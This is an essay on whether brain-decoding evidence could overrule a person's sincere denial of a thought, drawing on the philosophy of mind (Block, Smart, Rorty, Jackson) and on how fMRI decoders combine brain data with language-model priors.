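# Can brain evidence show what a person is thinking when the person does not feel it?

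## The question and the terms it needs

Brain decoding uses an algorithm, called a decoder, to infer from recorded brain activity what a person is seeing, hearing, imagining or thinking. The decoder outputs a label or text, which researchers usually check against what the person was looking at or what the person reports. A philosophical problem arises when the output indicates that someone is having a certain thought and the person honestly denies it. Whether the recording could ever outweigh the denial depends partly on neuroscience and partly on what it takes to think something.

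Here is an invented case. Ana is lying in a scanner with nothing to do. A decoder processes her brain activity and outputs the sentence "I should call my brother." The experimenter asks whether that thought has just gone through her mind, and Ana says no: she was listening to the noise of the machine, and her brother did not come into it. She has no reason to lie and is trying to answer well. She does have a brother, she does owe him a call, and if anyone asked her whether she ought to ring him she would agree at once. (The philosopher Richard Rorty put a man called Jones in a similar position.)

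### What it takes to think that something is so

People believe many things that they are not currently thinking. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), which takes the vocabulary of human psychology as a guide to interpreting AI systems, gives the example of Chalmers's belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he holds even when he is asleep. This belief is dispositional, meaning that it stays inactive until something calls it up. Someone who actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia is in an occurrent state, and an occurrent thought is one a person is having now. Nobody disputes that Ana has the dispositional belief that she should call her brother. The claim is that she was thinking it at that moment in the scanner. If a decoder responded to some trace of the stored belief, its output would be true of what Ana believes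 but false as an account of what she was thinking.

In *Occurrent states*, Bartlett (2018) complained that philosophers constantly distinguish occurrent states from others but hardly ever explain the distinction, and that one common assumption is that occurrent states are simply conscious states. On that definition, Ana has no occurrent thought if she has no experience of it, whatever a brain scan shows. Bartlett rejects the definition and proposes that occurrent states are active states, which leaves open whether an active state might go unfelt. Anyone who holds that all thinking is felt will still want to know why an unfelt active state should count as a thought.

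A thought also has a content, which is what it is about or expresses, such as that the shop is closed. The thinker holds that content in a particular way, which philosophers call an attitude. One person judges that the shop is closed, another fears it, and a third may merely suppose it to plan where else to buy milk. When philosophers write "thinking that p", the letter stands for a whole content, something that could be true or false.

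This is why "Ana was thinking that she should call her brother" is a much stronger claim than "the concept *brother* was active in Ana's brain". Chalmers makes the point with an AI system. If researchers found *kill* and *humans* active in it together, they still couldn't tell whether it was representing an order to kill people or a ban on killing them. Likewise, *brother* and *call* could be active in Ana because she thinks that her brother should call her, or that he called last week and there is no hurry. Even if we knew the complete proposition, we wouldn't know her attitude towards it. She might be judging that she should call, remembering her mother saying so, or considering the idea in order to reject it.

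Chalmers sketches how a "thought log", a full record of a system's thoughts, might look for a chess player. Each entry pairs a content with a label such as "goal" or "judge", and a judgment also carries a degree of confidence. The sentence from Ana's scanner has no such label. Chalmers adds that thought logs for humans exist only piecemeal, based mostly on behavior and occasionally on known correlations between brain states and attitudes.

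### Felt, accessible, reported

People use the word "conscious" for at least two things, and the standard distinction between them comes from Block (1995), *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. One is experience. A state is felt, or phenomenally conscious, if there is something it is like for the person to be in it, as with having a toothache or hearing a sound from the left. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples. His examples include thoughts, so in his sense a thought can be felt, just as a pain can.

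The other is access. A state is accessible if the person can use its content as a premise in reasoning and to rationally control action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of these, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have accessible states, but he thinks reportability is often the best practical guide to access. A state can be accessible without being reported, and most of what a person could report at a given moment goes unreported because nobody asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) distinguishes what a person actually accesses, for instance in giving a report, from what the person could access.

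A person could, at least in imagination, have access to a mental state without feeling it. Block describes someone with "superblindsight", who has no visual experience of a thing but finds that visual information about it simply pops into mind, much as the solution to a problem does. Block does not know of any real patient like this, but uses the case to show that access and feeling are different ideas.

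Ana's "no" bears more directly on access than on feeling. It is fairly direct evidence that she had no thought about calling her brother available to report when she was asked. Concluding that she felt nothing requires a further, contested step. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block asks how anyone could separate the neural basis of experience from the neural machinery of access, given that reports of experience depend on that machinery.

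Her answer also combines two claims that people seldom have reason to separate: that she had no experience of thinking about the call, and that she was not thinking about it. She could be right about the experience and wrong about the thought. Or perhaps that makes no sense, because a thought must be felt to count as a thought. Much of the dispute is about whether it must.

### Why a report might be missing

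Some people show no visible response to commands, but their brain activity indicates that they are following them. Doctors call this cognitive motor dissociation. The review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 2006 study in which Owen and colleagues asked a young woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her apartment. The scanner showed increases in blood flow like those of healthy volunteers. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, detected the condition in 60 of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, using brain scans, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp) or both. The same tests missed more than 60 percent of the patients who visibly followed commands, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient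 cannot follow them. Positive results can also be wrong. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings from patients who had received no command. Three of the analyses returned positive results for 14 to 23 percent of these patients, while the other seven stayed below about 7 percent. This casts doubt on particular analyses more than on the phenomenon.

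These patients are a poor model for Ana. They cannot say what they are thinking, so the experimenters use the recording instead, whereas Ana has answered and denied the thought. The experimenters also know which thought to look for because they asked the patients to think it, but nobody asked Ana to think about anything.

A person who can answer questions about her experience may still have failed to notice part of it. Block imagines someone deep in conversation who realizes at noon that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside and has been for some time. On his account, the person felt the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. One could also hold that the person did not feel the noise until then. If Ana's thought was like the drill noise on Block's account, she experienced it without noticing, and her denial is an honest mistake.

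Ana may also have forgotten the thought. Block cites experiments in which people count the vowels in a string of words. People can do this and afterwards be unable to recall or recognize the words, or even to guess above chance which ones they saw. Yet if "reason" was among them, they are more likely to complete the stem "rea-" as "reason". They retain some trace of the word, but not the kind of memory they would need to report it. Ana answers a moment after the event, which may be long enough for her to forget a slight thought.

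Another possibility is that the person had no experience at all. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex often have a blind region in their field of view. When an experimenter flashes a line there and asks what they saw, they answer "nothing", but some of them can guess reliably whether the line was vertical or horizontal, an ability called blindsight. Block provisionally accepts the patients' report that they have no experience of the line. He also counts their visual state as inaccessible, because a patient cannot reason from it until he has heard and believed his own guess.

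Strictly, the question about Ana concerns only a case in which she never experienced the thought. But she would give the same answer if she had experienced it and overlooked or forgotten it, so anyone who offers her as an example of unfelt thinking must first rule out inattention and forgetting. Blindsight is of limited help, because having enough information about a line's tilt to guide a guess between two options is quite different from thinking that one should call one's brother.

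### Two senses of "fix"

To say that brain evidence can "fix" what Ana is thinking could mean that the evidence can settle the question, that is, give us sufficient reason to believe one answer. It could also mean that some process in her brain constitutes the thought, that is, makes it true that she is having it.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, carefully distinguishes these questions. He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the charges of his particles and his entire physical history, and asks how to get from there to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. His question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how we could find them out, and he uses the all-knowing investigator only to dramatize it. Lewis presupposes, without argument, that two Karls exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believe, desire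 or mean.

If he is right about Ana too, the complete physical truth about her determines whether she was thinking of calling her brother. It doesn't follow that the scanner can settle the matter, because a recording captures only a small part of that truth and nobody has a rule for inferring the thought from that part. Conversely, a decoder might have such a good track record that its output gave excellent reason to believe Ana was having the thought, even if the activity it decoded was something other than the thought. A thermometer reading can similarly establish that a child has a fever without being the fever itself.

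The same gap appears with neural correlates of consciousness. Chalmers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on neuroscience, defines such a correlate as a minimal neural system whose states are sufficient, under certain conditions, for the corresponding states of consciousness. Much other brain activity also correlates with a conscious state, such as the activity that typically causes it or results from it. A decoder could work well using only that other activity, without measuring what constitutes the state.

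According to the identity theory of mind, experiences are brain processes and do not merely accompany them. Lightning is an electric discharge in the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* explains that we recognize lightning by looking but discover the discharge by theory and experiment. The two are still one event, and lightning was an electric discharge long before anyone could show it. So even if Ana's thoughts are brain processes, we still have to find out which process is which thought, and whether the one in the recording is the thought about her brother.

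Functionalism, by contrast, holds that a state counts as a thought or a pain because of its role, meaning its causal relations to stimulation, other mental states and behavior, whatever the state is made of (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). A creature with silicon in place of neurons could therefore be in pain. On this view, the pattern recorded from Ana's brain is a thought about calling her brother only if it plays the role of such a thought, for instance by making her inclined to look for her phone. A recording of the pattern alone does not show what role it plays.

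### From the recording to the claim

Getting from the scanner's data to "Ana is thinking that she should call her brother" takes six steps. A strong step does not make up for a weak one. For example, no level of decoder accuracy can show that an unfelt state is a thought.

1. Ana can be wrong about what she is thinking now, so her sincere denial does not close the matter by itself.
2. The decoder's sentence reflects activity in Ana's brain, and is not mainly a product of the algorithm's built-in expectations about what people tend to say.
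3. Researchers have calibrated the decoder against a ground truth, an independent standard for marking its output right or wrong, and that standard still holds for cases in which the person says no.
4. The activity represents that she should call her brother, as something she judges to be so, and does not merely vary with some related matter such as family or telephones.
5. A state can be an occurrent thought although there is nothing it is like for the person to be in it.
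6. The thought is Ana's own, and not just a state of some part of her brain that helps to explain what she does.

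## Whether brain evidence can overrule a sincere denial

In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers debated the authority of first-person reports, mostly using pain as the example because a person's own word seems hardest to challenge there. Smart's *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) defended the identity theory against a list of objections, including one about privacy. According to this objection, someone who sincerely says that she sees a yellowish-orange after-image, and has not picked the wrong word, cannot be wrong. But she can be wrong about a process in her brain, as can a scientist who is looking at it, so the experience and the brain process seem to be two different things.

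Smart replied that the difference lies in how people talk. Smith's own report is currently the only criterion for saying that he is having a certain experience, so speakers have adopted a rule that "(normally) what Smith says goes". Smart expected this to remain so until the brain-process theory was "much improved and widely accepted", which implies that a community that knew more physiology could adopt another rule. On this view, we accept Ana's "no" because we have no better criterion.

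Kurt Baier raised an objection in a 1962 paper, which Rorty (1965) quotes at length in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*. Baier granted that physiology might one day be so good that claims based on an encephalograph (an EEG machine) always matched truthful reports. If a reading then contradicted Smith's report of his own pain, we could infer that Smith was lying, but not that he was mistaken, because "such a mistake is inconceivable". In Baier's view, physiology can therefore give us evidence about other people's pains, but never the criterion, the standard that decides what counts as being in pain. He concluded that talk about experiences and talk about brain processes have different subject matters.

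Smart conceded, as Rorty quotes him, that no gadget attached to his skull could make him withdraw the statement that he has a pain "when as a matter of fact I feel a pain". If the gadget showed nothing in common among his brain processes on the various occasions when he felt pain, he said, he would give up the brain-process theory and perhaps become a dualist, someone who holds that mind and brain are different things.

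This concession does less for Ana than it might seem to. Smart describes a pain that he does feel and a machine that finds nothing, whereas Ana reports nothing and the machine finds something. Jackson (1973), in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*, separates two principles that bear on this difference:

- Incorrigibility: if S believes at time t that she is in pain, then S is in pain at t.
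- Self-intimation: if S is in pain at t, then S believes at t that she is in pain.

The first principle prevents brain evidence from overruling people who sincerely say they are in pain. Protecting a sincere denial requires something like the second principle, self-intimation, which rules out pain that a person doesn't notice. Self-intimation is plausible for severe pain but much less plausible for thoughts, since people presumably think many things without also believing that they are thinking them.

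### Jones and the encephalograph

Rorty thought Smart had discussed the less interesting case, so he described the more interesting one. In his story, scientists have found the same brain process in everyone who is in pain. They can explain all their generalizations about sensations with physiological laws, and doctors relieve pain only by manipulating the brain directly. Then a man called Jones thinks he has no pain, but the encephalograph shows that the pain process has occurred. Jones is watching the machine himself, so he has to ask whether he is mistaken, and nobody needs to wonder whether he is lying.

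Baier claimed that nobody can misjudge a pain. If he is right, Jones has nothing to check. Rorty thinks that Jones would check, and that he would first suspect himself of using the word "pain" differently from his neighbors. That would be misnaming, in which Jones recognizes his state but calls it by the wrong word. Misjudging would be failing to recognize the state at all, as a person taken in by an illusion fails to recognize what is in front of him. Baier's claim is useful only if we can find out whether Jones has misnamed his state or misjudged it.

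Rorty argues that when a person sincerely denies being in pain, we cannot tell whether he has failed to learn the word "pain" or is correctly reporting an unusual sensation. In his example, Jones is burned for the first time. He behaves like a man in pain, and the encephalograph shows the brain process that usually accompanies pain, but he thinks he feels none. He reports pain as everyone else does when something freezes, pricks or strikes him. When we explain that people also use "pain" for what they feel when they are burned, Jones grants that he feels something but insists that it is quite different from what he feels when he is pricked or struck. Rorty compares him to a man who otherwise uses "blue" normally but refuses to call blue a color because it is so different from red and yellow.

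The community could settle the matter by adopting a convention that anyone who has a burn, shows pain behavior and sincerely denies being in pain does not understand the word "pain". But the denial shows a misunderstanding only if the person really has the sensation that others call pain. The convention is therefore also a public criterion for being in pain, and it overrides what the person says.

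Baier therefore faces a dilemma. If such a criterion exists, other people can override a sincere report, even if everyone still says that a person who understands "pain" cannot be mistaken about it. If no such criterion exists, nobody can rule out that Jones does not know what pain is, so his denial cannot refute the theory. Rorty wrote that to call ourselves infallible under these conditions is "to pay ourselves an empty compliment".

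He also described how the criterion might come about. He imagined teachers giving children portable encephalographs that murmur "pain" in their ears whenever the appropriate brain process occurs. At first, the appropriate process is the one that accompanies sincere reports from people who learned the word in the old way. In time, it becomes whatever process engineers have always programmed the machine to respond to, much as a meter came to be whatever matches the Standard Meter. If a woman trained this way later reported pain, a listener could say he was sure she was sincere, but that her brain was not in the state the machine had taught her to call "pain", so her training had not worked. She would still be "unable to be mistaken", in the sense that anyone who grants both her sincerity and her grasp of the word must accept what she says, but listeners would have a standard way of refusing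 to grant her grasp of the word.

At the start of this story, the only reason to trust the machine is that its readings match what people say. The readings can overrule people's reports only later, once the community stops checking them against those reports.

### An unfelt pain or a disregarded report

None of this shows that Jones has a pain he does not feel. In the burning example, Jones admits that he feels something, and the dispute is over what to call it. In the first version, he does not admit to feeling anything, but Rorty's conclusion there is about what other people will do. For Rorty, asking whether Jones knows which sensations people call "pains" and asking whether he is a good judge of being in pain are two ways of asking whether we should disregard his reports.

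Anyone who thinks there is a further fact about whether Jones is in pain will be dissatisfied. Rorty replies that Baier has given no meaning to "private subject-matter" except "the kind of thing people report in reports that nobody can override". He imagines a culture in which an exorcist's sincere word settles whether a devil is in the corner. By Baier's method, devils would form a subject matter of their own, and nobody could explain the exorcists' reports as hallucinations. The parody is effective against inferring a special kind of object from a speaker's authority, but it does not show that people with toothache are in the same position as exorcists, who might all be hallucinating.

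Fowler, in *Rorty's Critique of the Privacy Objection to the Identity Theory*, makes what seems to me the decisive objection.

A criterion can make it reasonable to judge that something is so without being what makes it so. Dark clouds and thunder make it reasonable to say that a storm is coming, and a speaker who says this has not misused the word "storm" if none arrives. Suppose that several people report severe pain and all the public evidence supports them, while one man reports pain with no such evidence. Helpers who cannot treat everyone may reasonably override his report, but he could still be in agony.

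A rule for overriding Jones can settle what his neighbors should believe about him, but it does not put him in pain. In the story of the children the rule goes further, because it fixes what "pain" means. Fowler answers that people with a wholly public concept of pain do not mean what we mean by the word. Rorty denies that he has to concede this. If he does concede it, Jones has "pain" in a new sense, and if he does not, Fowler's distinction between settling a question and constituting a fact still applies. Either way, the rule does not give Jones an unfelt pain in the ordinary sense.

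Fowler also doubts that misnaming and misjudging are so hard to tell apart. We can check whether Jones judges that other people are in pain when he sees them burn themselves or bump a leg on the furniture. If he does, he probably knows what "pain" means, although we still wouldn't know whether his own burn produces an odd sensation.

*A Question About Sensations* (1978) credits Rorty with laying Baier's worries to rest. He did so in one respect, by describing intelligible circumstances in which people would set aside a sincere report because of brain evidence. This shows how a sincere report could lose its authority, but it leaves open what state Jones is in.

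Rorty adds that one Jones is no serious threat to the theory, although a sizable accumulation of such cases would be. His reason is a comparison of probabilities. A single man's misunderstanding of a word is more likely, before we look into it, than the failure of a theory that has worked for everyone else. Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose that one person in 1,000 misuses "pain" this badly, and that the chance of the theory being false is one in a million. After one denial, misuse is still the likelier explanation by a factor of 1,000. But if the first three people tested all deny being in pain, the chance that all three misuse the word is one in a billion, and a false theory is now 1,000 times likelier. (This assumes that the three learned the word independently, and that such denials are what we would expect if the theory were false.)

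Jackson argues that even one honest report could overthrow an empirical law, since something must be able to overthrow any such law and he sees no reason to exclude testimony. Defenders of incorrigibility need only expect that reports that contradict a law will be very rare when the law is well confirmed. Rorty's confidence about the single case therefore depends on having another explanation for the denial, namely that Jones has not mastered the word.

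### Whether introspection can go wrong

According to *What certainty teaches* (Bogardus, 2011), many materialists responded to Baier by accepting his implication that, if the mind is the brain, people can be wrong about their own pains. David Armstrong did so in 1963. He asked whether introspective knowledge is "incorrigible", by which he meant what others call infallible, or impossible to be wrong about, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. "Incorrigible" is also commonly used for a belief that nobody can show to be false, even if it is false.

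Armstrong argued that if introspection and its objects are both states of the brain, introspection must be "a self-scanning process in the brain", and a scanner can give wrong results. Drawing on David Hume, he also argued that being aware of a pain is distinct from the pain, and that we can always conceive of one of two distinct things existing without the other. So a person could sincerely report a pain that does not exist.

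Jackson answers that distinct things can still depend on each other logically. A husband is a different person from his wife, yet nobody can be a husband without having a wife. This is a fair reply to the argument from Hume. Armstrong also argued that saying "I am in pain now" takes time, so by the end of the sentence the speaker is relying on memory for how things were at the start. Jackson replies that incorrigibility concerns what a person believes at a moment, however long it takes to say it. This defends the principle but gives little support to a denial like Ana's, which relies on memory.

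*Introspection and Distinctness* describes a dispute between Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker, who denied that introspective beliefs are distinct from the states they are about. If the belief that one is in pain contains the pain, the belief cannot occur without it. Bogardus argues that defenses of this kind do not cover the belief that one is *not* in pain, because if that belief is true, there is no pain for it to contain. They therefore do not protect a denial like Ana's.

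Bogardus describes one way such a belief could go wrong. He supposes that the mind has one compartment for what a person experiences and another for what she believes, and that introspection is a mechanism that reads entries in the first and writes matching entries in the second. A surgeon could tamper with this mechanism so that the first compartment contains "there is fierce pain" while the second contains a denial. If introspection works by any chain of causes, some fault of this kind is possible, and a person could get good evidence that it had happened to her. Bogardus finds it incredible that he might have evidence of being in fierce pain without noticing the pain, so he rejects the premise that introspection works by a chain of causes. He concludes that a person is not a brain, or anything else with parts.

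That is a lot to accept for the sake of an intuition about pain. The intuition also depends heavily on the example. If we replace "there is fierce pain" with "I should call my brother", what the surgeon did no longer seems unbelievable.

### From pains to thoughts

Rorty left thoughts out of his 1965 argument, saying in a footnote that they would raise separate problems about meaning. The word "pain" means something that hurts, so a pain that nobody feels seems to lack what makes it a pain. We identify a thought by its content, so we can say that Ana is supposed to have thought "I should call my brother" without saying what it was like to think it. Some philosophers hold that thoughts must be felt too, but they need an argument for this, whereas with pain the people who need an argument are those who say it can go unfelt.

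Misnaming is also less likely in Ana's case. Ordinary conversation can show whether she knows what "brother" and "call" mean. She might misunderstand "going through your mind", perhaps by counting only words she hears in her head, but the experimenter can ask her about that. Once misunderstanding is ruled out, anyone who overrules her has to say that she misjudged what she was thinking. Such a mistake is easy to conceive with a passing thought, though Baier called it inconceivable with pain. So it makes more sense to say that Ana is wrong than that Jones is, but Rorty's way of dismissing Jones, by doubting his grasp of a word, mostly can't be used against her.

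The evidence is weaker in Ana's case. Jones had a burn and behaved like a man in pain, and the encephalograph reading was consistent with both. Nothing Ana did and nothing that happened to her suggests that she was thinking about her brother, so the decoder's sentence is the only evidence against her denial. Its strength depends on the decoder's error rate. A murmuring machine could not easily give the sentence authority by convention, either. For pain, the engineers need to pair one word with one process, but people can think indefinitely many things, so for thoughts the engineers would need a general rule for deriving whole sentences from brain activity.

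Some cases may also have no definite answer. Jackson discusses A. J. Ayer's example of a person who cannot say which of two lines looks longer to her. Ayer inferred that she could be wrong about how the lines look to her. Jackson suggests instead that the appearance itself is indeterminate, so neither line looks longer and they do not look equal either. A half-formed thought about a brother might also be indeterminate, and a decoder that always outputs a complete sentence would hide that.

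In 1970 Rorty returned to the subject and included thoughts. *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility* (Tortoreto, 2024) reconstructs this later account, in which incorrigibility distinguishes the mental from the physical. Rorty divided the mental into events (thoughts and sensations) and features (such as beliefs, desires and intentions). In Tortoreto's formulation, a person's belief that p at time t is incorrigible if and only if there is no accepted empirical procedure whose outcome would make it rational to believe not-p at t. Only reports of mental events strictly meet this condition. Reports of features come close, but later behavior can override them. If Ana says she has no wish to speak to her brother and then spends the evening dialing his number, her friends will doubt her. The more a belief or desire resembles a passing episode, the harder it is to correct the person who reports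 it.

By this standard other people can correct Ana about her standing belief that she should call, but not, so far, about whether she was thinking it in the scanner. That could change, because which procedures people accept depends on the state of science, as it did for Smart. Place (1989), in *Low Claim Assertions*, quotes Paul Feyerabend's explanation of why reports of thoughts and sensations seem so secure. "There is a table in front of me" leads to many predictions, such as that a glass will stay where someone puts it and that people will walk around the table. If one of them fails, the speaker may have to take the statement back. Reports of thoughts and sensations predict almost nothing, so almost nothing could show them to be wrong. If Feyerabend is right, a good theory of the brain would make these reports less secure by giving them consequences. For example, "I was not thinking about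 my brother" would then imply something about the scan.

Under Rorty's criterion, thoughts are mental events because reports of them are incorrigible. If a decoder became an accepted procedure for overruling people about their thoughts, those reports would no longer be incorrigible, and thoughts would no longer count as mental events. Awkwardly, better evidence that Ana had a thought she denies would then weaken the case for calling it a mental event. Rorty was prepared to accept this, and suggested what kind of scientific development could eliminate the mental. Tortoreto keeps a version of the criterion but rejects the elimination. It seems more natural to conclude that incorrigibility describes how people treat one another's reports, and that a thought is still a thought when that treatment changes.

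Tortoreto also describes mental events as occurrent states that the person is phenomenally aware of. On this description, Ana's authority extends only to the thoughts she feels.

The Hogan twins are a real case that comes close to giving someone a second witness. They are joined at the head, share a bridge between their thalami (structures deep in the brain), and report being directly aware of each other's sensations. Tortoreto argues that each twin's reports remain incorrigible, even though neither has exclusive access, because no empirical procedure could correct either of them. That is open to question, because if one twin reported a supposedly shared sensation and the other denied it, we would have some reason to think that one of them was wrong or that they did not share it.

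### Watching one's own brain

The philosopher Herbert Feigl and the psychologist Paul Meehl discussed the autocerebroscope, an imagined device that shows a person her own brain states as she reports on her experience. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967), Feigl grants that introspection is "often unreliable" but does not think that objective tests make it redundant. A doctor can test for chest pain, but the patient has the pain and can report it from direct experience. Closer To Truth's *Feigl's Double Knowledge of Raw Feels* traces his position to the idea that psychological and physical terms designate the same reality. A person using the autocerebroscope would have both objective and direct knowledge of her state at once. Jones is in much the same position when he watches his own encephalograph.

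The device has clear advantages for pain. Jones can compare the reading with what he feels as he feels it, without relying on memory or on anyone else's honesty. It would work less well for Ana. Reading the word "pain" does not hurt, but if the screen displays "I should call my brother", reading it will make her think of calling him. She could no longer tell whether she had the thought before she read the sentence. The experimenters could hide the screen until she had answered, but then she would have to compare the sentence with her memory of what she had been thinking.

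## How a decoder gets from brain activity to a thought

Rorty's encephalograph only had to recognize one brain process and produce one word, but Ana's decoder produced a whole sentence. How much that sentence counts against her "no" depends on where its parts came from. A real decoder's output comes partly from the brain activity, partly from the labels researchers gave earlier recordings and, if the output is a sentence, partly from a language model trained on other people's writing.

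### From a scan to a label

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow, which follow neural activity by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a number for each, so one scan is a list of perhaps 100,000 numbers. Researchers then usually treat each recording site, here a voxel, as one dimension of a space, so that a whole pattern of activity becomes a single point in it (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022, *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*).

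Two sites are enough to show the idea. Suppose we scan a man three times while he looks at faces and three times while he looks at houses. We write each scan as a pair of numbers, with the activity at site A before the activity at site B:

- Faces: (8, 3), (7, 2), (9, 4)
- Houses: (3, 8), (2, 7), (4, 9)

The average face scan is (8, 3) and the average house scan is (3, 8). A simple classifier gives each new scan the label of the nearer average. The points equally far from both averages form the line A = B, which is the decision boundary. The classifier therefore outputs "face" whenever A is higher than B, as it is for a new scan at (6, 5).

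A fair test uses scans that were not used to draw the boundary, because with 100,000 voxels and a few thousand scans, some boundary will nearly always separate the training scans perfectly, even if the labels are random. The accuracy also means little unless it is compared with guessing. Guessing is right half the time with two equally common labels and 1 percent of the time with a hundred, so 50 percent accuracy with a hundred labels is more impressive than 90 percent with two.

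Now suppose the man closes his eyes and thinks about lunch, and the scan lands at (7, 6). The classifier outputs "face" because it has no label for lunch and cannot output "neither". We can't infer anything about this scan from how well the classifier did on faces and houses.

An encoding model works in the opposite direction and predicts brain activity from a description. In the toy example, it would predict (8, 3) for a face and (3, 8) for a house. To decode a scan, we choose the description whose prediction fits best. The squared distance from (6, 5) is 8 for "face" and 18 for "house", so we again choose "face". With two labels, this method only adds steps, but it is very useful for sentences because nobody can record a person's response to every possible sentence. Researchers use a language model to turn text into numerical features of its meaning, then estimate how each voxel responds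 to those features. The encoding model can then predict the activity for a sentence the person has never heard.

### Where the labels come from

In the toy example, the experimenter knew what was on the screen and labeled the scans accordingly. Most research on decoding language does the same. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 723 people who were reading or listening to known texts. When such a decoder outputs "brother", it means the activity resembles what researchers recorded when people read or heard that word. If a participant's mind wandered, the recording was still labeled with the words of the text, not with what the participant was thinking about.

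Labels can also come from an instruction. Nawa and Ando (2014), in *Classification of Self-Driven Mental Tasks from Whole-Brain Activity Patterns*, asked eleven people either to count down or to recall an episode from their lives, for 32 seconds at a time. A classifier identified the task from a single scan with an average accuracy of up to 82 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An output of "counting" means that the activity resembles what people produce when asked to count, so it is reliable only to the extent that they followed the instruction. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field, add that researchers have to distinguish the experimental cue from the content they want to decode. If a participant reads "brother" on a screen and then imagines saying it, a decoder might succeed by using the lingering response to reading the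 word.

Nobody showed Ana anything or asked her to think of anything, so neither kind of label is available for what she was thinking, and the only remaining source is her own report. Researchers could interrupt her many times, ask what was going through her mind, and label the preceding scans with her answers. If the decoder then output "I should call my brother", that would mean her brain activity resembled the activity recorded before she reported that thought. All the training examples are thoughts she acknowledged, so they provide no independent way to check whether she had a thought she denies.

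### How a decoder writes a sentence

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that produced continuous text from fMRI. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes how they scanned three people listening to 16 hours of stories, fitted a decoder to each person, and then played new stories. The output was usually a loose paraphrase. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder output "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". When participants imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could identify the story from the output. The decoder also generated rough descriptions of silent films as participants watched them.

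Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, explain the method, which is based on Bayes' rule. If S is a word sequence and R is the recorded response, then

P(S | R) ∝ P(R | S) × P(S).

The encoding model supplies P(R | S), the probability of this recording if the person was hearing those words. The language model supplies P(S), the probability of those words before considering the recording. The program cannot score every possible text, so it builds the text gradually. It keeps a short list of promising beginnings, has the language model generate likely continuations of each, scores these against the recording, and keeps the best for the next round.

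Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the language model makes "I should call my brother" 20 times as probable as "I should call my plumber", while the recording is 5 times as probable if Ana was thinking of the plumber. The decoder would then favor the brother by 4 to 1, although the brain evidence favors the plumber. Using expectations this way is fine if they are good, but a language model's probabilities come from what people write, which may be a poor guide to what Ana thinks about in a scanner. To weigh the recording against her denial, we would need to know how well the recording fits each sentence, which the decoder's output does not show.

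Antonello and colleagues therefore set their chance level by having the language model write text without any brain data. On similarity of meaning, their best decoders scored an average of 23 standard deviations above that level. For one participant, the encoding model identified the right passage among more than 140,000 alternatives for over 30 percent of about 900 scans. The decoded texts are less impressive. In one passage of a test story, the narrator has no shoes and no wallet, is glad to have her cigarettes, and is running away from someone with a terrible temper. From one listener's brain activity, the decoder produced a story about an exhausted person and an upset girl; from another's, advice about finding jobs and helping a son; and from the third's, an account of having no savings and an abusive, alcoholic father. The third text is recognizably closer than the others, but the passage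 mentions neither a father nor drinking. As Yang and colleagues stress, choosing among candidates, reconstructing a meaning and transcribing exact words all produce text but require different tests.

Researchers can measure how much of a decoder's performance comes from its language model by giving it the wrong brain data. In *BrainLLM*, Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023) fed brain recordings directly into a language model along with the preceding words of the story, and compared matching recordings with recordings from other moments. On data from eight story listeners, the score for overlap with the words they heard was 0.190 with the matching recordings and 0.167 with the mismatched ones, so the decoder reached nearly nine tenths of its score with the wrong brain data. Human judges preferred the output from the matching recordings 48 percent of the time, preferred the other output 39 percent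 of the time, and could not decide in the remaining cases.

The matching recordings still helped, and they tended to help more when the words were harder for the language model to predict, although the correlation was weak. After the prompt "I'm just standing there like", a participant perceived "the proverbial deer in headlights". The model produced "a deer in the headlights" with the matching recording and "an idiot" with a wrong one. This is a problem for Ana's decoder, because "I should call my brother" is a very ordinary sentence that a language model could easily produce without brain data.

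A more extreme case is the fMRI decoder in *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026), which chose the correct next word from 100 candidates 43 percent of the time. It still scored about 43 percent when the researchers replaced all the brain data with zeros. Compared only with the usual chance level of 1 percent, the original score would have looked like a striking success.

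Other recent decoders do pass tests of this kind. *MindAlign* (2026), which decodes inner speech from fMRI with the help of an image, performed better with real scans than with random ones for every participant. *Brain-CLIPLM* uses EEG only to select keywords, and a language model then builds a sentence around them. The keywords carried information about the particular sentence that the language model alone could not supply. If Ana's decoder worked like this, "brother" and "call" might come from her brain activity and "I should" only from the language model.

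### Mind captions

The 2023 decoder worked only on the person it was trained on. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* reports that researchers have since transferred such decoders to new people by matching their brain responses with those of earlier participants who watched the same silent films. Participants in 2023 could also defeat the decoder by doing another mental task, such as naming animals, while a story played.

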